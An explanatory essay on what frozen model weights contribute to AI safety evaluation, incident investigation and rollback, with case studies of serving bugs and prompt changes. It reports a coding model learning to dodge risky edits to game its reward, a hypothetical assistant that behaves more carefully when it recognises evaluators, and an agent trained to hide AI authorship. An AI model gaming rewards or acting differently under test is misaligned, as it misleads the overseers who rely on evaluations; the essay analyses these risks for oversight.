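# What Fixed Model Weights Contribute to AI Testing, Incident Investigation and Rollback

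## What fixed weights are and how a model reaches its users

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network made of layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, the network makes predictions about a huge body of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes. Developers normally stop changing the weights when training ends, then test the model and release it. Every user gets the same weights until the company releases another model. A model whose weights do not change while it is in service is called a frozen model. Safety testers, incident investigators and business customers all rely on the weights staying fixed, though researchers disagree about how much this helps them.

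### From weights to text

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. During training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and a single run can produce many of them. A checkpoint that a developer offers to users or testers under a fixed version name is called a snapshot.

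Given some text, the network uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, rather than to retrieve a ready-made reply. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the input "So long and thanks for" and a four-word vocabulary. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all four, so "all" gets 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44. The others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A separate piece of software, the sampler, then picks one word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next word.

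The sampler has its own settings, the most common of which is temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax converts them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At the lowest setting, the sampler always picks the most likely word, so the same input produces the same text every time, provided the probabilities are identical. Developers seldom run chatbots this way because the text is generic and repetitive.

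So what fixed weights fix is a set of probabilities. If someone runs the example a hundred times at a temperature of 1, "that" should turn up about eight times. Two people who get different answers to one question may be using exactly the same model, and a single odd answer is weak evidence that anyone has changed anything. (Small numerical differences between runs can also move the probabilities a little, with the weights untouched.)

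### Weights, configuration and serving stack

People use a model's weights only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The system's configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the output: the standing instructions, tools, memory, filters, numerical precision and sampling settings. Its serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model and return its output.

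Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because the company publishes a good deal about how it serves the model. Software developers reach it through Anthropic's programming interface (API) by requesting the ID "claude-opus-5". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every such ID stands for one snapshot. The company does not update the weights behind an existing ID, and it releases each new version under a new one. Older IDs carried a date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929", and the API also accepted the shorter "claude-sonnet-4-5", an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Current IDs also refer to fixed snapshots, though some people mistake them for aliases because they have no date.

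The chat app's configuration changes quite often. The app opens each conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions and facts that comes before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives three versions of it, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The July prompt has no section on medicines. The October prompt adds one for users who say that a medicine is for a child. It tells the model to ask for age and weight if it has neither, look up the product's label, and give no dose from memory if it cannot find the label. A parent who asked the same question about a child's medicine in August and in November could therefore get a different sort of answer from the same weights. The November prompt adds a passage on helping people decide how to vote.

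A prompt can also supply knowledge. Opus 5's reliable knowledge stops at the end of May 2026, but the model can answer questions about Anthropic's suspension of two other models in June, under US export controls, because the prompt has a paragraph about the suspension. Up-to-date answers therefore don't show that anyone has retrained the model.

Anthropic's *System prompts* states that these edits apply to the app but not to the API. It also states that the published text is used for some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions the company does not publish. An outside tester who reaches Opus 5 through the API is therefore testing the same weights the app uses, but in a configuration that most app users never encounter.

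Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can change while a model's ID and weights stay the same, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. It calls all three infrastructure. In the terms used above, the classifiers and sampling settings belong to the configuration and the router belongs to the serving stack, but the boundary is blurry and makes little difference.

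The router can change which set of weights answers a query, so one product name can cover more than one set. When a user of Claude Fable 5.2, a more capable model than Opus 5, asks about certain topics in areas such as cybersecurity, Anthropic's safeguards may send the query to Opus 5 instead. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Two product names can also share one set of weights. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

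### The release cycle

Deployed models change through separate releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. The developers train CodeBot on code up to a cutoff date, freeze its weights, test it for safety and ability, and release it. Users work with this frozen version for months, and it does not learn from them during that time. Meanwhile, the developers collect feedback and eventually train CodeBot v2, a separate copy that nobody outside uses until they have tested and released it.

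In the cycle above, a conversation held today goes into the training data of a later version and doesn't change the version the user talked to. Companies' own descriptions can blur this. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that ChatGPT improves by further training on their conversations unless they opt out, which can sound as if the chatbot learns during a conversation.

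New model versions now come out quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, according to its *Release notes*, Fable 5.1 on 1 September. By 9 November, the chat app's prompt listed Fable 5.2. Each of these three versions, which appeared within five months, has its own ID.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs a much faster cycle for its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that can deliver a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts the users' reactions into reward signals. It then computes an adjustment to all the weights, runs the new version through its test suites to check for serious regressions, and deploys it if the results are good. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5,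 the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

The same loop can also teach the model behaviour its makers did not want. Composer once learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the edit rate was falling, and changed the reward.

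Composer still counts, just barely, as a frozen model in the sense used here, because each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users and has passed some test before it reaches them. But a five-hour loop leaves time for automated test suites and presumably little else, certainly not for the structured probing by outside experts that a government institute would carry out. The shorter the interval between releases, the less testing can be assumed to have come before each one.

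### Four levels of adaptation

A system can adapt to its users without a new release in several ways, most of which leave the weights unchanged. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by where the adaptation takes place. They start from a frozen baseline and add three levels of continual learning (CL).

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
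|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that receives every question on its own |
| In-context (CL1) | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends | A chatbot that follows a correction from earlier in the conversation |
| Storage-based (CL2) | An external store that the system reads and writes | Across sessions | Memory in a chatbot; files that an agent keeps for itself |
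| Parameter-based (CL3) | The system's parameters, including the weights | Across sessions | Experimental methods that update a model from its use |

Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if it does not adapt at all, even within one conversation. Hardly any chatbot on the market meets that standard. Here, "frozen model" is used more loosely to mean that the weights are fixed, so it covers the first three rows of the table. The model in a chatbot with memory is therefore frozen, although the chatbot as a whole adapts.

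CL1 and CL2 are already common. In-context learning happens whenever someone puts examples or corrections into a prompt. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this changes the context and the activity inside the network but not the weights. Stored memory has become a default. Anthropic has had it switched on since August 2026 for Free, Pro and Max subscribers across chat and its Cowork app, and users can edit or delete each item on a settings page.

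CL3 is mostly still research. It includes systems that rewire how their component models connect, but the part that bears on fixed weights is in-service learning, meaning a change to a deployed model's weights in response to its use. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases and one-off fine-tuning that a user starts, because neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation. Composer is therefore outside CL3, though its loop, which runs several times a day and ends with an automatic test, comes close. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off.

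This discussion mainly concerns the step from CL2 to CL3. Adaptation is already risky before that step. Long conversations can wear down a model's refusals, and Pacchiardi and colleagues count this among the failures of CL1 in current systems. The step changes where adaptation is stored. A conversation or memory file is text, which an investigator can read, copy, delete, or store next to the version name of the model that used it. If a document library returns something harmful, its owner can remove the document, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out. But removing a harmful pattern from the weights means altering the parameters, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

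The step to CL3 could also take two forms, which would cause different problems. A developer could update one central model from everybody's use, so all users would share the same weights on any given day, but those weights would differ from last month's. Or each user's copy could learn separately, so there would be no single deployed model to test, only many copies that started out the same and became increasingly different. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe both possibilities in a formal model in which each interaction updates the system's internal state.

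### Three uses and three views

Fixed weights have three main uses. First, tests run before release provide evidence about the same weights that people go on to use. Second, an investigator can replay a past interaction, running the model again from a recorded point to find out why it did what it did. Third, customers and developers can keep using an earlier version or return to it. A customer can pin a version by continuing to request a named snapshot after newer ones appear, and a developer can roll back a bad release by returning traffic to the one before it.

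People disagree about how much fixed weights contribute to testing, incident investigation and rollback. Some think the frozen model is the right thing to test because evaluators then examine the same model that users get, a view the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative states most directly. Critics answer that the weights are too small a part of the system to provide that much assurance, since a new prompt, filter or router can change what users see while the version name stays the same. Others hold that a model can keep changing if someone can examine and approve a controlled process of change. Pacchiardi and colleagues come close to this view when they ask evaluators to study how a system's behaviour can develop after release.

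## The case for testing a frozen model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a government institute examines an AI model. The institute receives model M from the developer, runs its tests and writes a report on M's abilities and risks. The developer then releases M, or holds it back. The report tells the public something useful because the M that the institute tested is the M that people go on to use. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

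1. The test measures the behaviour of model M.
2. M is the model that the developer releases.
3. M does not change while it is in service.
4. People use M in ways that resemble the test.

If all four are true, the test result is evidence about what users will get. This argument doesn't require current tests to be good. A crude test of M still gives some evidence about M, and a better test would give more. But if users have a different model, even an excellent test of M is only indirect evidence about what they will get.

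### What freezing secures

Freezing the weights makes premise 3 true by definition and lets people check premise 2. A fixed set of weights is a computer file, so anyone who has both the tested file and the released one can compare them. If the weights changed every hour, there would be no single released file to compare. Few outsiders have access to both files today, and the Initiative concedes that companies reveal little about how often they update their models.

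Freezing a model does not help establish the other two premises. Evaluators may still fail to find the prompt that brings out a dangerous ability, and the model may still behave more cautiously when a prompt looks like a test. Users may also ask for things that the evaluators never thought of. This probably gets worse the longer a frozen model stays in service, since people's requests change over time.

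The assumption that M stays fixed may already be wrong inside AI companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how a company could assess a model, deploy it internally and then keep training it on the company's own code. One assessed model could also become several variants, each adapted to a different job. A company has a reason to keep its public models fixed because outside customers want stable versions, but it has less reason to fix the models its own staff use. Each change might look too small to require a new assessment, even if together the changes alter the model substantially.

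### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose evaluators draw 3,000 prompts independently at random from a large pool of requests, and a model fails on none of them. If the model fails on a fraction p of the pool, its chance of passing all 3,000 prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance is just under 5%, and for higher rates it is lower still. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate on the pool is no higher than about 0.1%.

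This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials with no failures. Drug regulators use it for side effects that nobody in a clinical trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and warns that the absence of a side effect in a trial does not show that the drug doesn't cause it.

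*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the failures to expect in service by multiplying the failure rate per request by the number of requests. With a bound of 0.1%, a model that receives 10 million similar requests a day could fail up to 10,000 times a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from the test. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, evaluators would need to run about 30 million prompts without a failure. Real test sets are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts them at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day for models in service.

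Freezing the weights keeps the 0.1% bound valid for everyone who sends that kind of request until the next release, though it doesn't make the bound tighter. If the weights change in February and nobody examines the change, the 3,000 results from January describe the old model and no longer establish a bound for the one people are using.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a series of trials in which the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one trial to the next. Past results would then not help predict the next trial, and no amount of testing could show that it was safe to stop testing.

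Real updates aren't arbitrary, and a model that has changed slightly will presumably fail about as often as it did before, so it would be odd to throw away January's results entirely. Engineers face a similar problem when they redesign a product and want to reuse the old version's reliability record. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that old data often represent a changed system poorly, and recommends estimating the effect of the change itself, which takes expert judgement. For an AI model, this could mean showing that an update had turned acceptable answers into failures on at most 0.05% of requests. The bound on the failure rate would then rise from 0.1% to 0.15%. Test results can therefore still be used after an update, but only if someone measures what the update did. Proposals for limits on drift depend on this kind of measurement, which a frozen model doesn't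 need.

The bound also covers only the kind of prompt that the evaluators used. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) limits its bound with similar care. Its system translates plain-language descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs, and it reached an error-free result in all 604 test cases. The paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of four underlying models. If each model had supplied a quarter of the cases, the bound for any one model would be about 2%.

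The wording of a prompt also matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used an AI model to write 25 new versions of harmful queries, then estimated how likely each version was to produce a harmful answer. Small rewordings that kept the meaning could shift the estimate, so a result on one query is weak evidence of how the model behaves in general. Estimates from many queries were much better at approximating the risk on untried queries. A test of 3,000 varied prompts is therefore much more informative than 3,000 runs of the same prompt.

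Evaluators can get more out of a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues do this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. A model might refuse a query 999 times in 1,000 and answer it once, and a test that asks only once would probably miss that answer. The researchers take the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, fit a line to them on a suitable scale, and extend it to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. These forecasts also need a model that stays the same, because an update could change the elicitation probability of every query.

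Li and colleagues point out that if an event is too unlikely to appear in any feasible sample, and the harm it could do has no limit, sampling can't put an upper bound on the expected harm. This is still true when the weights are frozen.

### How evaluations expire

The Initiative's argument about learning models uses CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Now suppose that CodeBot's weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. The Initiative describes three ways in which the evaluators' findings could stop being true over six months:

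- CodeBot talks to security researchers who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and it becomes better at exploiting them. The test of its abilities is now out of date.
- Some users object when it refuses, saying that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates reward user satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give in more often.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and it becomes more careful with them than with ordinary users.

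None of this requires a decision by the developer or an attack. The model's refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour, and nothing protects them from later learning. The Initiative therefore says that an evaluation of such a model has a half-life, meaning that the report describes the model less accurately as the model learns.

Testing the model continuously may not solve this, because a model that learns from everything it sees also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. Chan raises the same concern in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, and adds that current evaluations cost too much to run continually.

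CodeBot is a thought experiment, and "half-life" suggests a steady rate of decay that the Initiative does not measure. The loss of refusals also depends on what the developer chooses to reward, and a developer who anticipated the problem could leave arguments about refusals out of the training data. Still, a milder problem has already occurred with Composer, Cursor's coding model, which learned to put off risky edits even though Cursor tests each version before release. CodeBot's updates would reach users without that testing.

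### The last-mover advantage

A developer trains a model in stages, and each stage can overwrite some of what came before. Safety training usually comes near the end, testing follows it, and then the weights stop changing, so nothing that happens in service can overwrite what safety training put into them. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) call this the last-mover advantage in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, and they expect in-service learning to remove it.

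Their post, part of a series on the online forum LessWrong, credits Samuel Knoche with an earlier version of the concern. Knoche argues in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that safety training works through a model's existing concepts. A model may learn to refuse requests it classes as harmful. If it later learns to class some of those requests differently, it may stop refusing them, even though nobody has changed the rule about harm.

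Subramani and colleagues are also concerned about what a model would learn from. During ordinary post-training, a company can choose its training material and remove anything that encourages bad behaviour. A model that kept learning after deployment would go through something like an extra stage of training, aimed at doing well at whatever job it had. They compare this to how someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time. They also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

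They expect two main kinds of safety work to suffer, along with some methods for controlling models that developers don't trust. The first is testing before release, which would become less informative. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of scenarios, but a model that has worked somewhere for months will have accumulated a long history in which one event led to another, and evaluators would struggle to invent a realistic one in advance. They could test the model at intervals while it was in service, but that would be expensive.

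Data filtering would also protect less if a model kept learning. Some developers remove dangerous material from the pre-training data so that the model never learns it, but a model that kept learning could pick up the same material from its users. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces, which would be harder to catch than a dataset that someone uploads all at once to retrain a model.

Part of this argument also applies to frozen models with memory. A model with frozen weights and several months of stored notes would also be hard to test realistically before release, so the last-mover advantage is already weaker for chatbots and agents with memory than for a model that starts every conversation afresh. But Subramani and colleagues think the risks are much worse when updates are unreadable, as weight changes usually are, unlike written notes, and when updates can move the model any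 distance from the version that evaluators tested. They are cautiously optimistic that tests before release will be good enough for models whose updates are limited and stored as text.

They also think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose learning is both unbounded and opaque. They can imagine companies keeping such models mostly for internal use and releasing tested snapshots, although competition from openly available models could push companies to go further. Another possibility is a small amount of extra character training every day, before the updated model returns to service. Safety training would then come last again, but only until the next day's learning.

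However, a frozen model keeps its mistakes along with its safety training. If it behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw, the developer usually has to edit the system prompt or wait for the next release, whereas a model that could learn in service might be quick to correct, as Subramani and colleagues acknowledge. The developer can also lose the advantage of being the last to change the weights if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download and retrain it.

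### Pooling evidence across copies

Every copy of a frozen model has the same weights, so a failure that one user discovers is evidence about the model everyone else is using. Suppose a model fails once in every million requests. Someone who sends it 20 requests a day would wait about 137 years, on average, to see a failure. If all users together send 10 million requests a day, the failure occurs about ten times a day. If even one of the users who see it reports it, the developer can study it and protect everyone.

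Other industries rely on this kind of evidence. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses how engineers use a component's service record to justify using it in a new application. For the more demanding safety levels, it cites a recommendation of a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment. The recommendation also includes detailed documentation of changes, even minor ones. Without that documentation, engineers could not tell which hours of operation came from the current version of the component.

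Pooling also helps testers find kinds of failure they haven't imagined. Li and colleagues estimate the chance that the next session with an AI system will contain a type of failure nobody has seen before. If the system and the mix of tasks stay fixed, this chance can only fall as the list of known failures grows. In 4,961 real sessions with coding agents, where the failures fell into 538 types, the chance started at about 15% and dropped slowly to below 10%. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10%, far more than most individual users could provide.

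Frequent releases leave less time to collect this evidence. Cursor has reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint of its code-completion model and gather data for the next round of training. If a service with 10 million requests a day replaced its model every two hours, each version would handle about 830,000 requests. That is enough to find common failures, but a one-in-a-million failure might not appear before the version was replaced.

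The evidence would be much weaker if each customer's copy learned separately. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 sets of weights a day. In Chan's other scenario, half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about its owner. At 20 requests a day, one assistant would take 150 days to handle the 3,000 requests in the example above, and its weights would keep changing during that time. A failure in one assistant would still be a reason to check the others, since they would all have started from the same model, but it would no longer show that the others had the same fault.

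A drawback of identical copies is that they all have the same weaknesses. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past a frozen model's refusals can use it, or sell it for use, wherever that model runs with similar safeguards. The prompt will probably keep working until the developer adds a filter or releases a new version.

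## The objection that the weights are only part of the system

Critics say that fixed weights guarantee very little by themselves, because a developer can change how a product behaves without changing its weights, for example by adding a filter that blocks certain prompts.

Their objection depends on what M means in the Initiative's argument. If M is the weights, freezing them keeps M the same, but no test measures the weights alone, because evaluators always run them with some prompt and sampler, on some chips. If M is that whole system, the test does measure M, but freezing the weights is not enough to keep M the same.

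Pacchiardi and colleagues write a system's output as a random draw from p(· | z, x), where x is the latest input and z is the system's internal state. The state includes earlier messages and stored memories as well as the weights. Suppose a user mentions in March that they are vegetarian, and the app saves a note. When they ask for dinner ideas in June, the app gives the model the note along with the question. The note makes the model less likely to suggest chicken, although no weight has changed.

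### Serving faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in how it served its models, which McAllister describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

The first was in the router, which from 5 August sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and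 stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so customers of the same model had very different chances of running into the fault. Anthropic classes this as an infrastructure fault, though servers set up for longer texts could in principle hold slightly different weights.

The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPUs, a type of AI chip made by Google. The system occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

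The third fault was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the sampler chooses one. Anthropic used an approximate method to save time, and a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method lose the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", losing "all" would raise the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.59, even though the network had computed every score correctly. Claude Haiku 3.5 had this fault for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

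A bound on the failure rate may no longer hold if even a minority of requests is misdirected to a configuration that nobody tested. If a share s of requests runs in such a configuration, where the failure rate is f, the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean prompts covers only the remaining requests, and the overall failure rate could be as high as (1 − s) × 0.1% + s × f. In practice nobody would know f, but if s were 16% and f were 1%, the overall rate could reach 0.24%, more than twice the original bound.

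Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because, McAllister explains, Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug was also intermittent, so a prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults as resolved, but by 17 September the company counted three.

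Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. Hearn has a point, because a unit test can show that a sorting routine drops its top item more directly than a broad test of the model's abilities can.

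### Prompt changes at xAI

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X, so people notice quickly when its prompt changes. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company removed it.

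On 14 May, someone again changed Grok's prompt without permission, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

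Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, xAI updated code that handled posts before they reached the model. The update added a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI switched it off on X after about 16 hours. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers looked for the responsible lines with ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what difference each one made. They blamed three instructions, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints. One encouraged Grok to offend people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to join in when a thread already contained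 hate speech.

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had also edited Grok's published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed. The published prompt presumably wouldn't have shown what the old code was adding, so outsiders would need the complete text that reached the model to work out which instructions were in force.

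A system prompt can shift a model's politics, though not always in the direction its writers want. To measure the effect of xAI's edits, The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through the API under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, when asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under the prompt of 6 July. By 11 July, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData (2025).

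### Declines in coding tools

Claude Code had another bad spell in March and April 2026. This time neither the API nor the weights had changed, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the product:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays. Users preferred the better results, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
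- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

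The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own use of the product. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Testing each component separately would not have revealed how the two changes interacted.

OpenAI's experience with its coding agent, Codex, tempers the objection. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that an investigation found no single large cause for users' complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and Codex became less accurate each time it summarised a long conversation to save space. A sampling bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two months of prompt changes had done no measurable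 harm, and neither had two stray newline characters that the software was adding to each request. Many configuration changes make little difference, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will matter.

The Codex team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing another 80. If 60 flags could be set independently, they would allow 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. No developer could test them all, which is a good reason to have fewer flags.

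### Freezing the rest of the system

Defenders of frozen models can accept all this and reply that prompts, filters, tools and software can be frozen too. A developer can give each a version number, test them together and restore them later. On this view, the incidents show that developers should freeze more than the weights. The Times's experiment supports this, because reporters with no special access to xAI largely recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by restoring its old prompts.

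Fixed weights also make faults in other parts of the system easier to find and undo. If a model's weights are changing while engineers remove lines from its prompt, the engineers can't be sure which change affected its behavior. And if Grok had been learning from its conversations during those 16 hours in July, deleting the old instructions might not have removed what it had learned while following them.

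To freeze a whole system, a developer would need a release record listing every component that can affect the output. Most of the components listed below changed in at least one of the cases above.

| Component | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Version name and a checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed, for the main model and any substitutes | ChatGPT's smaller fallback models |
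| Routing | Which model and servers handle which requests | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers |
| Instructions | The complete text, including anything that code adds | Grok in July 2025 |
| Input format | How software turns messages and tool descriptions into tokens | Codex's extra newlines |
| Reasoning and sampling | Effort level, temperature, cut-offs and limits on allowed tokens | Claude Code's lower default effort |
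| Context handling | Maximum length, and rules for summarising or deleting earlier text | Claude Code's lost reasoning |
| Memory | Rules for saving and retrieving notes, and the notes used in tests | The vegetarian's saved note |
| Tools | Versions, permissions and sources of data | Web search |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds, and what happens to a blocked request | Fable 5.2 queries passed to Opus 5 |
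| Serving software | Code, compiler, settings and numerical precision | Haiku 3.5's dropped tokens |
| Hardware | Type of chip and its settings | Codex's older machines |
| App | Version number, feature flags and experiments | The display change that hid Claude Code's bug |

The source for the fallback models in the first row is OpenAI (2026). According to its release notes, ChatGPT switches paying users to GPT-5.4 mini when they reach their GPT-5.4 Thinking limit.

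If different users get different servers or experiments, the developer needs a log showing which components handled each request, in addition to one record per release. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that ran it.

The components also have to work together. A 2026 outage at OpenAI followed a routing change that was incompatible with the version of an internal service then in use. A separate bug in OpenAI's deployment system made it harder to restore the old configuration.

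A record also depends on people following the rules, and xAI's employees bypassed theirs at least once. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and it wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. Outsiders still see only what companies choose to publish. When GPT-5.5 became worse in Codex for about two days in May 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed two issues but did not explain them (Editor J, 2026, *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*).

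### Memory and live tools

Some entries in the record can't be frozen without making the product less useful. In May 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a model that could make better use of their past chats, files and Gmail. If the company froze that material on release day, the model couldn't help with an email that arrived the next morning. Evaluators also can't test the model with all of this material in advance, because it is private, differs for every user and includes things that haven't been written yet.

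Live search has the same problem. Users who asked Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got an answer about "MechaHitler". According to an explanation from xAI quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about Grok's earlier behaviour. The old instructions were no longer in Grok's prompt, but what Grok had written under them was still online, where the search tool could find it. xAI had no practical way to freeze the web's contents, and it changed the prompt again.

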